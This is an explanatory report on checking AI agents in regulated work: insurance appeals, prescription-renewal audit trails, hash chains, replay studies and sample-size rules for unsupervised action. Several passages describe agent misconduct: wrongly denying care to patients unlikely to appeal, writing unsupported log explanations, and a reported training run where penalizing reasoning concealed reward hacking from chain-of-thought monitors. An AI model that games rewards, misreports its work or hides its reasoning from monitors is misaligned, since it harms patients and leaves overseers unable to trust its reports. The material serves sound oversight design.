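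Outcomes also depend on more than the agent's decision, a problem known as confounding. *medR* (2026), a study of treatment decisions in intensive care, notes that a robust patient may survive poor care, while a very sick one may die despite the best care. An agent rewarded for survival could learn to prefer the treatments doctors give to healthier patients. In the study's tests, rewarding only the final outcome gave the worst results for both sepsis and ventilation.

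The hardest problem to fix is that many outcomes become visible only if someone decides a case in a particular way. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of a judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Only released defendants can fail to appear in court, so nobody learns what the others would have done. Work in regulated industries has many similar gaps:

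| Outcome | Visible only if | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Loan default | The lender approves the loan | Rejected applicants who would have repaid |
| Overturned denial | Someone appeals | Wrong denials that nobody contested |
| Tax correction | The authority audits the return | Errors in all other returns |
| Adverse drug reaction | The patient takes the drug and someone reports the reaction | Unreported reactions, and what would have happened after a refused renewal |

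A lender can't tell how rejected applicants would have repaid just by looking at similar applicants it approved. The loan officer may have approved those applicants because of something that isn't in the file, such as a convincing explanation for a missed payment. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) also points out that if officers always reject a certain kind of applicant, the data contain no outcomes for that kind.

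### What insurance appeals reveal

Medicare Advantage plans are private health insurance for Americans on Medicare, most of whom are over 65. They often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment in advance. The health research organization KFF reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed.

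The 80.7% overturn rate covers only appealed denials, which are not typical because people are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case, so it can't be read as the share of all denials that were mistakes. Overturned appeals made up $0.115\times0.807\approx9.3\%$ of all denials, and nobody appealed another 88.5%. If every overturned denial was a mistake and every upheld one was right, the share of mistaken denials could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all the uncontested ones were right, to 97.8%, if they were all wrong. Even the lower figure may be too high. As KFF notes, some requests may have lacked documents that the insurer received only on appeal, so the first decision may have been correct on the evidence available.

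Overturn rates are also a poor way to compare insurers. Kaiser overturned 51.0% of appealed denials and Centene 95.5%. Kaiser's denials may have been better, but its patients appealed only 1.6% of them, so the two rates may come from very different kinds of cases.

A random sample of decisions gives a better estimate of the error rate than appeals do. The inspector general of the US health department, HHS OIG (2022), reviewed 250 prior authorization denials from one week in June 2019, whether or not anyone had contested them. Coding experts read every case file, and physicians examined the medical records in some cases. The review found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2019, insurers overturned more than 80% of the denials that people appealed, which is over six times the estimated error rate. Counting reversals in the sample would have underestimated the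 error rate, because insurers reversed only about 3% of the denials (Advisory Board, 2022) and left most of the wrongful ones in place.

### What an agent would learn from overturned decisions

Suppose an insurer penalizes its agent for every denial it later overturns. The simplest way to avoid the penalty is to approve everything, because nobody appeals an approval. To prevent that, the insurer might also reward the agent for the money each denial saves.

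Let $S$ be the amount saved by a wrongful denial, $p$ the chance that the patient appeals and wins, and $c$ the penalty for an overturned denial. The denial saves money only if it stands, so it increases the agent's expected reward whenever

$$(1-p)\,S-p\,c>0,\quad\text{or}\quad c<\frac{1-p}{p}\,S$$

If wrongful denials are overturned as often as the average denial, $p$ is 0.093, and the penalty must be nearly ten times the amount saved to stop the agent from gaining by them. For patients who appeal only 2% of denials, it must be about 61 times that amount. With a penalty between those levels, the agent would gain by treating most patients fairly and wrongly denying care to those least likely to appeal, perhaps because they are very ill or have a doctor with little time for paperwork. If the agent also writes the denial letters, it could improve its record by making an appeal sound hopeless.

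### Repairing the signal

The most direct repair is to review a random sample of the cases that nobody contested. Let $a$ be the share of denials that people appeal, $e_A$ the error rate among those, and $e_U$ the error rate that reviewers find in a random sample of the rest. The error rate for all denials is then

$$e=a\,e_A+(1-a)\,e_U$$

If all the overturned denials were errors and reviewers found errors in 10% of the uncontested denials, the overall error rate would be $0.093+0.885\times0.10\approx18\%$. The reviewers should not know what the agent decided or whether anyone appealed. The insurer should sample approvals too, because people will rarely complain when an agent approves unnecessary surgery.

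Expert review of a random sample of denials can show whether they followed the rules, but not whether the rejected borrowers would have repaid. To find out, a lender can approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject and accept some losses. A clinic can't ethically withhold medicine at random, but it can send a random share of the agent's refusals to a pharmacist before they take effect.

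### Training models on real outcomes

Forecasting is the easiest place to train on real outcomes, because the model's predictions don't affect the events. In *FutureWorld* (2026), agents estimate the probability of future events and receive their rewards once the results are known. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also trains a language model on events that have since been resolved, and reports substantial improvements in accuracy and in how well the model's probabilities match what happens. An agent that approves loans doesn't have this advantage, because its own decisions determine which outcomes it sees.

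In medicine, *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) describes a language model for liver cancer whose training reward includes components for survival, reasoning and format. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses outcomes to train a separate value model, not the language model. The language model proposes treatments, and the value model helps select one. Each hospital record used to train the value model ends with a score of +1 or −1 for the patient's outcome, and the score shrinks by 1% for every step back in time. In a 20-step record, a good outcome is worth $0.99^{19}\approx0.83$ at the first step. This spreads a late signal over earlier decisions but doesn't remove confounding, because doctors chose the recorded treatments partly according to how ill each patient was.

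Simulations can remove much of the luck from outcomes. The study of simulated businesses restores a business to its exact state on a given morning and has the model continue from there four times with the same random events, so any difference in the results must come from the model's choices. A hospital can't return a patient to an earlier state and try again, so *medR* rewards immediate improvements in a patient's condition and uses deaths only to test whether that reward leads to good treatment.

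## What an audit trail can prove

A pharmacist who reviews a December prescription renewal in March needs to know what information the agent had at the time, because the patient's chart may have changed since. An audit trail preserves that information and records which checks ran and who approved the renewal. How much it proves depends on who wrote each part and whether anyone could have changed it later.

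### One entry in full

Ordinary software logs are often inadequate for reconstructing what an AI agent did. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a security team that tries to do this from unstructured, incomplete logs scattered across several systems. The paper proposes a structured record for every decision. A shared identifier links the records of one task, so an auditor can also see which ones are missing.

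*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans it rejected. In regulated work, a usable record also needs the versions of the rules and the model, the results of checks, any refusals and approvals, and the identity of everyone involved. The invented entry below records the renewal of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug:

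| Field | Content | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 48213, 4 December 2026, 09:14:07 | Log service |
| Identity | Renewal agent, own account, acting for Dr. Osei | Login system |
| Versions | Model 5.2, instructions 31, renewal policy 12 | Deployment system |
| Inputs | Copies of the prescription (10 mg daily), last visit (3 June) and kidney test (9 June) | Patient-record system |
| Tool calls | Read the chart, read the test results, proposed 180 tablets, proposed 90 tablets | Gate |
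| Checks | Dose unchanged: pass. Visit within a year: pass. Kidney test within a year: pass | Gate |
| Refusals | 180 tablets, because the policy allows 90 | Gate |
| Approval | None required under policy 12 | Gate |
| Outcome | Order 77120 accepted at 09:14:09 | Pharmacy |
| Explanation | "Stable on this dose. No side effects reported." | Agent |

The entry contains copies of the inputs because the chart may change, and a link would show a later reader only the current version. The gate should write most of the entry before it sends the order and add the outcome afterwards. If it wrote everything at the end, a crash just after sending could leave the pharmacy with an order that the clinic has no record of.

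### How a hash chain exposes changes

An append-only store accepts new entries but provides no way to change or delete old ones. Someone who controls the underlying disk may still be able to, so a log can also use a hash chain. A hash function, such as SHA-256, turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, the fingerprint $h_i$ of each entry covers both its text $e_i$ and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

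$$h_i=H(e_i,\,h_{i-1})$$

Suppose a gate has a fault and sends the wrong dose to the pharmacy. The trail has three entries, with invented and shortened fingerprints:

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14 Agent proposes 20 mg | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | 09:31 Pharmacist approves 10 mg only | 3fa1 | b72c |
| 3 | 09:32 Gate sends order for 20 mg | b72c | 58de |

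To hide the fault, someone changes entry 2 to "approves 20 mg". What happens next depends on how much else that person changes:

1. If they change only the text, a program that recomputes the fingerprint gets e904 instead of b72c and reports the alteration.
2. If they also replace the stored fingerprint with e904, entry 3 still gives b72c as the previous fingerprint, so the chain breaks there.
3. If they correct that link too and recompute the fingerprint of entry 3, which becomes 16c7, the whole chain is consistent again and the check passes.

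A hash chain therefore needs a copy of the latest fingerprint stored where the clinic's staff can't change it. If an outside auditor received 58de that morning, a chain with 16c7 in its place won't match the auditor's copy.

The outside copy also reveals entries missing from the end of the log, which a chain check alone can miss. In the example, deleting entry 3 leaves two entries that are still consistent with each other. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a filter for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, acknowledges that its own chain check accepts an empty or truncated log.

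Hashing can't detect an entry that was false when it was written, or one that the system never wrote. If the gate had recorded 10 mg and sent 20 mg, the chain would have preserved the error. The clinic can find such errors only by comparing its trail with someone else's records. If the pharmacy received 1,000 orders from the agent and the trail contains 998, two entries are missing.

The logs behind a study of financial agents had both kinds of problem. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports that the logs gave a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the requests had not set a temperature, which controls how much randomness a model uses. A hash chain would have preserved that entry without showing that it was false. The software had also rewritten the logs of cases in which the agent's decisions varied, replacing the tools' outputs with empty lists. A hash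 chain that covered the original logs would have exposed the rewriting.

### An action, a procedure and a decision

People may use a trail to support three different claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

| Claim | Evidence in the trail | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent renewed the prescription | The gate's record and the pharmacy's order number | The pharmacy may never have dispensed the drug |
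| The agent followed the clinic's procedure | Check results, refusals and the policy version then in force | A check may have a fault, or the policy may omit a legal duty |
| The renewal was right | Only what the checks happen to reveal | Anything that the procedure doesn't cover |

Suppose the patient had messaged the clinic two weeks earlier about swollen lips. Lip swelling is a known and potentially dangerous reaction to lisinopril, and the patient should stop taking the drug. If policy 12 doesn't require the agent to read messages, every check passes and the audit trail is the same as it would be for a patient who is doing well.

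A clean trail is evidence that a decision was correct only to the extent that the recorded checks pass right decisions more often than wrong ones. With the validator in the first section, 2.3% of the renewals that passed were wrong, compared with 10% of all renewals. If a check passed right and wrong renewals equally often, 10% of those that passed would still be wrong. The trail doesn't show how good its checks are, so a firm that wants to show that its agent's decisions are right also needs expert review or outcomes. The trail makes that review easier because it can show whether the agent read the message about swollen lips and ignored it, or never opened it.

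### The agent's explanation is a statement to check

The agent must not write the parts of the record that others will treat as evidence. In the example entry, the patient-record system supplied the inputs, the gate recorded the tool calls, and the pharmacy confirmed the order. Their records can be wrong, but the agent can't change them to make its work look better.

The agent wrote "No side effects reported", but the tool calls show that it never opened the patient's messages. The sentence may be true, but the agent had no basis for it. Khatchadourian proposes measuring the share of an agent's checkable claims that the retained evidence supports, though the study's logs were too incomplete to measure this. An unsupported explanation can do harm beyond the record, because explanations can sway a monitor, as happened with Claude Fable in the trading simulation.

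Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a firm may want to keep that text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring it for signs of intended misbehavior, but warns that this misses some cases and may stop working as development practices change. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are already weakening.

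### What happens when training penalizes the reasoning

Google has described how training can make written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give an account of a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

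| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The problem had probably grown, but a supervisor who counted suspicious words would have concluded that it had shrunk by more than half. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the features that suggest them did, then every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the number of unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 46.

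In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking were about as frequent at the end as at the start, so the penalty is probably why they stopped in the penalized run. This evidence comes from one small run and one comparison, and the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

A clinic that rewarded its agent for thorough, well-argued log entries would create a similar incentive. The agent could earn the reward by writing "Reviewed messages, no side effects reported" whether or not it had opened them. Penalizing the agent for admitting that it skipped a step would be worse, since the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to leave the admission out.

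The clinic should therefore base the reward on fields the agent can't write, and leave out explanations and reasoning. But an agent rewarded whenever the gate records that it opened the messages may learn to open them and ignore their contents. The trail would then show a review that had no influence on the decision.

### Agentic Redux and a billing rule

One can prove that software logs every decision if its design is simple enough. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) proves this for Agentic Redux, a design that began as a way to apply the billing rules for drug tests in Arizona's AHCCCS health program.

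The rules are hard to apply because several teams each hold part of the information. A patient who has gone more than 90 days without a positive result can have three definitive tests (precise, expensive laboratory tests) in 90 days. After a positive result, the limit becomes one every seven days. In Sterling's example, a patient called David is in the 90-day group and has a negative definitive test on 23 March. On 26 March, a cheaper test detects opioids, and the provider orders a definitive test to confirm the result. A billing agent that still has David in the 90-day group would count this as his second test in 90 days and expect the program to pay. But the positive result has moved him to the limit of one test every seven days, so the program won't cover it.

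In Agentic Redux, separate agents handle laboratory orders, billing and clinical history. Each sees only its own part of the records and can only propose changes. A central program, which Sterling calls the meta-agent, handles the proposals one at a time:

1. It applies the proposed change to a candidate version of the records.
2. It runs every rule on that version, in a fixed order, until one fails.
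3. If all the rules pass, the candidate becomes the new official version. If one fails, the records stay as they were, and the meta-agent rejects the proposal or escalates it to a person, as that rule specifies.
4. It adds exactly one entry to the log.

Sterling proves that if the records satisfy the rules at the start, they satisfy them after every step, whatever the agents propose. A second theorem shows that every decision produces one log entry, which the program never modifies.

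Each entry has five fields: an identifier, the time, the outcome (approved, rejected or escalated), the proposed action, and the rule that failed, if any, with a message. This is much less than the lisinopril entry contains, but it allows an unusually strong check. Because an action's effect depends only on the records, the action and the time, an auditor who has the original records and the program can repeat every approved action in order and rerun all the rules at each step. The auditor can't tell from the log why an agent proposed an action, because the log doesn't include what the agent saw or which model it used.

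The guarantee holds only if the rules express the real policy, and Sterling notes that the system will faithfully enforce a badly specified one. The information must also be accurate. If nobody enters David's positive result, the meta-agent will approve the second test, and the log will accurately record the approval of a claim that the program won't pay. A supervising clinician can also approve changes that break the rules, so when a person is in the loop, the proof covers only cases where that person's decisions follow the rules.

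The theorems also cover only what the program does. They don't prevent an administrator from editing the stored log, so a clinic would still need a hash chain. Sterling recommends adding separate monitoring, because real software has bugs that the mathematical model doesn't.

### Running a decision again

An auditor may want to replay a decision to see whether the agent would make it again. Khatchadourian analyzed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on two invented financial tasks. In one, the agent handled alerts about suspicious transactions, and in the other it dealt with faulty data. Each model worked on the same cases three or eight times. The table shows the share of cases in which every run agreed:

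| Model and task | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same tools in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, alerts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, alerts | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, alerts | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, faulty data | 84% | 56% | 26% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent. The figures also depend on the number of runs. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all match 73% of the time, but eight runs will all match only 43% of the time. Qwen and GPT-OSS had eight runs per case and Claude had three, so its answers had fewer chances to differ.

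The final decision alone is not enough, because runs that end in the same decision can include different actions. When Claude Sonnet 4 processed a record with a negative trade price three times, the final decision was "quarantine" each time, but the model called the tool that escalates a case to a person only in the first run. Those decisions may not all have come from the model, because the software filled in "quarantine" whenever it couldn't find a valid decision in the model's answer, and the logs don't show when it did so. Khatchadourian also points out that agreement doesn't make a decision correct, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

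Other designs avoid variability by not running the model again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that stores every response from the model and the tools, then returns the stored response when the same request comes up during a replay. A strict mode fails if any step depends on something outside the log, such as the current time. *Faramesh* (2026) replays only the decision to permit an action, not the agent's reasoning.

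*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) reports a replay of this kind in which a program reconstructed all 7,500 harmless actions that an agent had carried out in a test, using only their records. For a clinic, such a result would show that the gate applied its rules to the recorded inputs and that the records were complete enough to repeat its decisions, but not that the inputs were true. *Proof of Execution* (2026) makes a similar point about its own replay method, which establishes consistency with the recorded context and nothing about the outside world. Khatchadourian's follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (2026), also separates how well a replay matches the record from how well the record matches what actually ran.

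### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). High-risk uses include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, but generally not monitoring a loan to a company. Under Articles 19 and 26, the system's provider and the firm that uses it must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, so a firm should confirm the current date in the amended text.

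In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 sets conditions for electronic records that Food and Drug Administration rules require, such as those from drug manufacturing and clinical trials. It generally doesn't cover a clinic's ordinary prescription renewals. Part 11 requires a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail of each entry that creates, changes or deletes a record. Changes must not obscure earlier information, and the firm must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself. The rule dates from 1997 and refers to the actions of "operators", so an agent should have its own account. If it used an employee's login, the trail would not show which of them made an entry.

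Since a 2022 amendment, SEC Rule 17a-4 has let brokerage firms keep required electronic records either in storage that nobody can rewrite or erase, or in a system with a complete, time-stamped audit trail that lets the firm recreate an original after someone changes or deletes it. A hash chain alone would not qualify for the second option, because it can reveal that a record has changed but can't restore the original.

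Firms also have to work out which of an agent's outputs count as records. In *AI compliance*, a discussion from the law firm Reed Smith, Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026) explain that this depends on how the firm uses the output. Evidence from a compliance process may be a record, while a draft that an employee edits and saves elsewhere may not be. The case for keeping records is clearest for a chatbot's conversations with customers. Rules on internal use are less settled, and some firms keep those exchanges longer because they don't know how regulators will respond. For an agent that places orders or renews prescriptions, it is safer to keep the full record of every action, because the firm may not be able to reconstruct later what information the agent had.

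## How many checked cases justify unsupervised action

A complete audit trail lets a clinic review any prescription renewal its agent has made. The clinic still has to decide how many renewals pharmacists should check before the agent acts alone, and how many they should keep checking afterwards.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose pharmacists check $n$ renewals and find no errors. If the agent's true error rate is $\theta$ and its errors are independent, it had a chance of $(1-\theta)^n$ of getting through without one. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

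$$(1-\theta)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad\theta=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule of three to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication. Under this rule, after n cases without an error, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true error rate is about 3/n. Utah set a threshold of 250 cases for prescription renewals by AI. Even if all 250 are free of errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

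One or two errors change the result considerably:

| Errors found | Upper bound | With 250 cases | Cases needed to get below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.2% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.9% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.5% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 4.2% | 10,500 |

In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) criticize the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. That record can't rule out an error rate as high as 25.9%. The chance that the eleventh action fails is a different figure, about 8% if every error rate seemed equally likely beforehand.

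Taneja and Weber's software requires an unbroken run of approvals and restarts the count after each rejection. In a sample of fixed size, 59 approvals without a rejection are enough to rule out a 5% error rate with 95% confidence. Under the restart rule, an agent with exactly that error rate would need 392 reviewed actions on average to get 59 approvals in a row. Taneja and Weber present the 392 as the amount of review the rule requires, but it also shows that such an agent will eventually qualify, so a clean run taken from a longer record doesn't provide 95% confidence. A firm should set the sample size in advance and count every case in it.

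A low error rate per action can still mean many errors in total. At 0.5%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions will make five errors on average and has a 99.3% chance of making at least one.

### Sampling after release

Once the agent acts alone, pharmacists can review a random share of its work. Suppose 1,000 renewals contain 10 errors and pharmacists review 10% of the renewals. Each error has a 90% chance of escaping review, so the chance that they see none of the errors is about $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, they would have to review about 26% of the renewals.

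Reviewing a larger share of risky cases finds more errors for the same effort. Say a validator flags 100 of the 1,000 renewals as unusual, and those contain 8 of the 10 errors. Reviewing 60 flagged renewals and 40 others would find about five errors on average, whereas a random sample of 100 would find one. The 5% error rate in the first sample overstates the overall rate of 1% because flagged renewals are overrepresented. To estimate the overall rate, the clinic must weight each error by the number of cases its review represents, which is about 1.7 for a flagged renewal and 22.5 for any other.

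The weighting works only if every case has some chance of selection. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work a week, and that people read about 50 of those. A sample of flagged transcripts can't show how many problems the monitors miss.

With sequential sampling, the clinic reviews the evidence after every case and stops when it has enough. Checking the 3/n bound each time would give the agent too many chances to pass by luck, so the clinic needs a stricter rule, such as a running score that starts at 1. To test for an error rate below 2%, the clinic could multiply the score by 1.0153 after each correct renewal and by 0.25 after each error, and let the agent act alone once the score reaches 20. Each factor is the probability of that result at an error rate of 0.5% divided by its probability at 2%. An agent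 with an error rate of 2% or more has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs. An agent with a perfect record reaches 20 after 198 cases, compared with 149 for a fixed sample, and each error adds about 91 more.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) describes a sequential method of this kind for language models. The method needs a verdict on every case, including those where the model doesn't act, so it is better suited to work with a cheap validator than to work that a pharmacist has to check.

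Under any of these plans, a bound for all cases may not hold for a rare group. If 3,000 clean renewals include only 30 for blood thinners, the bound is 0.1% overall but about 10% for blood thinners. The clinic would need about 3,000 clean blood thinner renewals to bring that group's bound below 0.1%, so continuing to review every blood thinner renewal may be more practical.

### Correcting for an imperfect check

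These calculations assume that the reviewer recognizes every error. If a validator or judge does the checking, the failures it reports are a mixture of wrong cases that it caught and right ones that it rejected. With $\rho^+$ for the false accept rate and $\rho^-$ for the false reject rate, the observed failure rate is

$$f=(1-\rho^+)\,\theta+\rho^-(1-\theta)$$

Solving for the true error rate gives

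$$\theta=\frac{f-\rho^-}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. The renewal validator in the first section failed 12.5% of renewals, with a false accept rate of 20% and a false reject rate of 5%. The formula gives $0.075/0.75=10\%$, the same rate the pharmacists found. The estimate still depends on experts, because someone has to measure the check's two error rates on cases with known answers.

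Even an accurately corrected error rate doesn't show how much the errors cost. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments and gets 200 of them wrong. A check accepts 10 of the wrong ones (5%) and rejects 98 of the right ones (1%), so the measured failure rate is 2.88%. The formula correctly converts this to an error rate of 2%. But the 190 errors that the check caught were wrong invoice numbers, which cost €50 each to sort out, while the 10 it accepted each sent €20,000 to a fraudster who had changed a supplier's bank details. Those 10 payments were only 5% of the errors but made up 95% of the potential loss. A firm should therefore measure false accepts separately for its most expensive kinds of error.

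The estimate is also sensitive to small mistakes in the false reject rate when errors are rare. If that rate were 2% instead of 1%, the same 2.88% would imply an error rate of only 0.9%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the check is weak, because it then divides by a small number. It also considers a method that starts with the error rate experts find in a sample, then adjusts it according to the difference between the check's results on that sample and on all cases.

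A weak check that reports no failures provides little reassurance. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that detected only about 20% of the kinds of defect in the work of agents handling transactions. If a check catches each error with a probability of 20%, 250 clean verdicts are consistent with an error rate as high as $3/(0.2\times250)=6\%$, compared with 1.2% for a check that catches every error. If nobody has measured how many errors the check catches, clean verdicts put no upper bound on the error rate.

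### When review costs more than it saves

An agent should act unsupervised only if the expected loss from its errors is below the cost of reviewing them. Let $H$ be the harm from an error, $s$ the share of that harm that the firm can catch and reverse in time, and $c$ the cost of a review. The rule is then

$$\theta\,H\,(1-s)<c$$

The table applies it to two kinds of action by an agent with 250 clean cases of each, using invented costs:

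| | Bookkeeping entry | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from an error | €400 | €20,000 |
| Share caught and reversed | 75% | 0% |
| Expected loss at an error rate of 1.2% | €1.20 | €240 |
| Cost of a review | €5 | €5 |
| Highest acceptable error rate | 5% | 0.025% |
| Clean cases needed to show it | 60 | 12,000 |

The agent can post entries alone, but someone should approve each payment. The firm could instead cap unsupervised payments at €400, which would reduce the expected loss to €4.80. The firm would then have to stop the agent from splitting a large payment into small ones.

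Using the upper bound for $\theta$ is deliberately cautious. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can lead to poor decisions, and recommends weighting all plausible error rates by how likely they are. If all rates were equally likely beforehand, the average error rate after 250 clean cases is 0.4%. The expected loss on a payment is then about €79, so the payment still needs review. The choice of method matters more when the two sides of the rule are close.

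The rule also assumes that a review catches every error. In *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, Srivastava (2026) credits reviewers only with the catch rate that tests with planted errors can demonstrate. If they catch 17 of 20 planted errors, their observed rate is 85%, but the 95% lower bound is about 66%. Srivastava also counts an audit after payment as preventing nothing, because the money has already gone. Such an audit reduces the loss only if the firm recovers some of the money.

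An agent's losses can be acceptable in a pilot but too high at full volume. In one of Srivastava's invented scenarios, 1% of an agent's actions are unsafe, each costs $200 if it goes through, and the firm will tolerate losses of $300,000 a year. A pilot with 300 cases a day would lose $219,000 a year even without review. At 1,644 cases a day, the annual loss would be $1.2 million, so review would have to stop 75% of the unsafe actions. The firm's reviewers can handle 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the errors they see, so they would stop only 31% of the unsafe actions. The pilot would meet the loss limit, but it would not test whether the reviewers could keep up at full volume.

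### Acting only when confident

A firm can use selective automation, in which the agent acts alone when a confidence score is above a threshold and escalates the other cases for review.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this on clinical audits, in which agents read a patient's record to answer questions such as whether a CT scan was followed by kidney injury. The agents also stated how confident they were. The researchers chose a threshold for each of 16 systems on 375 cases, then froze it and tested it on another 375. A system qualified if the 95% lower bound on accuracy, counting both automatic and reviewed verdicts, was at least 76%. The last row of the table follows from the others:

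| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review, first 375 cases | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a reviewer | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lower bound | 79.7% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy of unreviewed verdicts | 78% | 84% |

The two models are equally accurate, but Claude Sonnet 5 needs a quarter less review because its confidence predicts its errors better. Another system, GLM-5.2, had an estimated accuracy of 76.2% but didn't qualify because its lower bound was 72.5%.

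All these results assume that reviewers are right 90% of the time, but nobody measured their accuracy. The target is also low for regulated work. Claude Sonnet 5 qualified even though about one in six of its unreviewed verdicts was wrong, so a clinic should set a separate limit on errors in the cases nobody reviews.

Conformal risk control is a way of choosing the threshold that comes with a guarantee. The firm takes $n$ cases with known answers and, for each possible threshold, counts the number $k$ in which the agent would have acted and been wrong. It then picks the most permissive threshold that satisfies

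$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the target. With 999 cases and a target of 1%, the threshold can allow up to nine such errors. By contrast, *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) picks a threshold that worked on a validation sample, and acknowledges that this gives no guarantee about later cases.

The guarantee limits the expected share of all cases, including those where the agent does not act, in which the agent acts and is wrong. If $\alpha$ is 5% and the agent acts on only 20% of cases, a quarter of its actions could be wrong. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, so one unlucky sample can produce a threshold that is too permissive. It also assumes exchangeability, meaning that new cases come from the same mixture as the calibration cases, so that their order carries no information.

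*CRC-Router* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the method to decide which AI readings of chest X-rays to accept. It set a separate threshold for each of 14 findings, with a target of at most 5% of all readings being both accepted and wrong. Averaged over the findings, the system accepted 91.3% of readings, and 3.9% of all readings were both accepted and wrong, compared with 9.2% when it accepted everything. It met the target for every finding except collapsed lungs, where the rate was 5.9%.

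A low error rate can be misleading when a disease is rare. If 2% of patients have the disease, a model that always reports its absence will be wrong in only 2% of cases and meet a 5% error target while missing every patient who has it. For such diseases, a clinic needs a separate limit on missed cases.

### Approving payments with fresh evidence

Fraud teams face the same decision every day, with evidence that keeps getting older. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) simulates random audits of past transactions to decide which payments a bank could approve automatically. A fraud model scores each payment, and the system approves low-scoring payments without review only if audits show that less than 2% of them are fraudulent.

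On one day in a set of online payments, the system had 6,643 audited payments with scores low enough for approval, and 85 of them (1.28%) were fraudulent. The upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.91%, just within the limit. The bound would have been about 1.5% for a single threshold chosen in advance, but the system needed a stricter one because it tests many thresholds every day. It approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments and left 490 to analysts, who also audited 308 of the approved payments. In total, analysts reviewed 798 payments, or 24.4% of the day's payments. Of the approved payments, 41 (1.48%) turned out to be fraudulent.

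Raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% reduced the share of payments analysts reviewed from 27.0% to 23.2%, but the share rose to 29.5% at a 20% audit rate and 37.6% at 30%. At 5%, the system had too little evidence to approve as many payments, while at the higher rates the audits took up more of the analysts' time.

The audited payments were 15 days old on average. Deng proves that past audits can't bound today's fraud rate without an assumption about how fast it can change. The calculation above assumes no change. If the bank allows for the fraud rate rising by 0.05 percentage points a day, the share of payments it can approve automatically falls from 84.4% to 5.4%. The bank has to choose that allowance itself, and choosing zero because it permits the most automation would ignore the risk the allowance is meant to cover.

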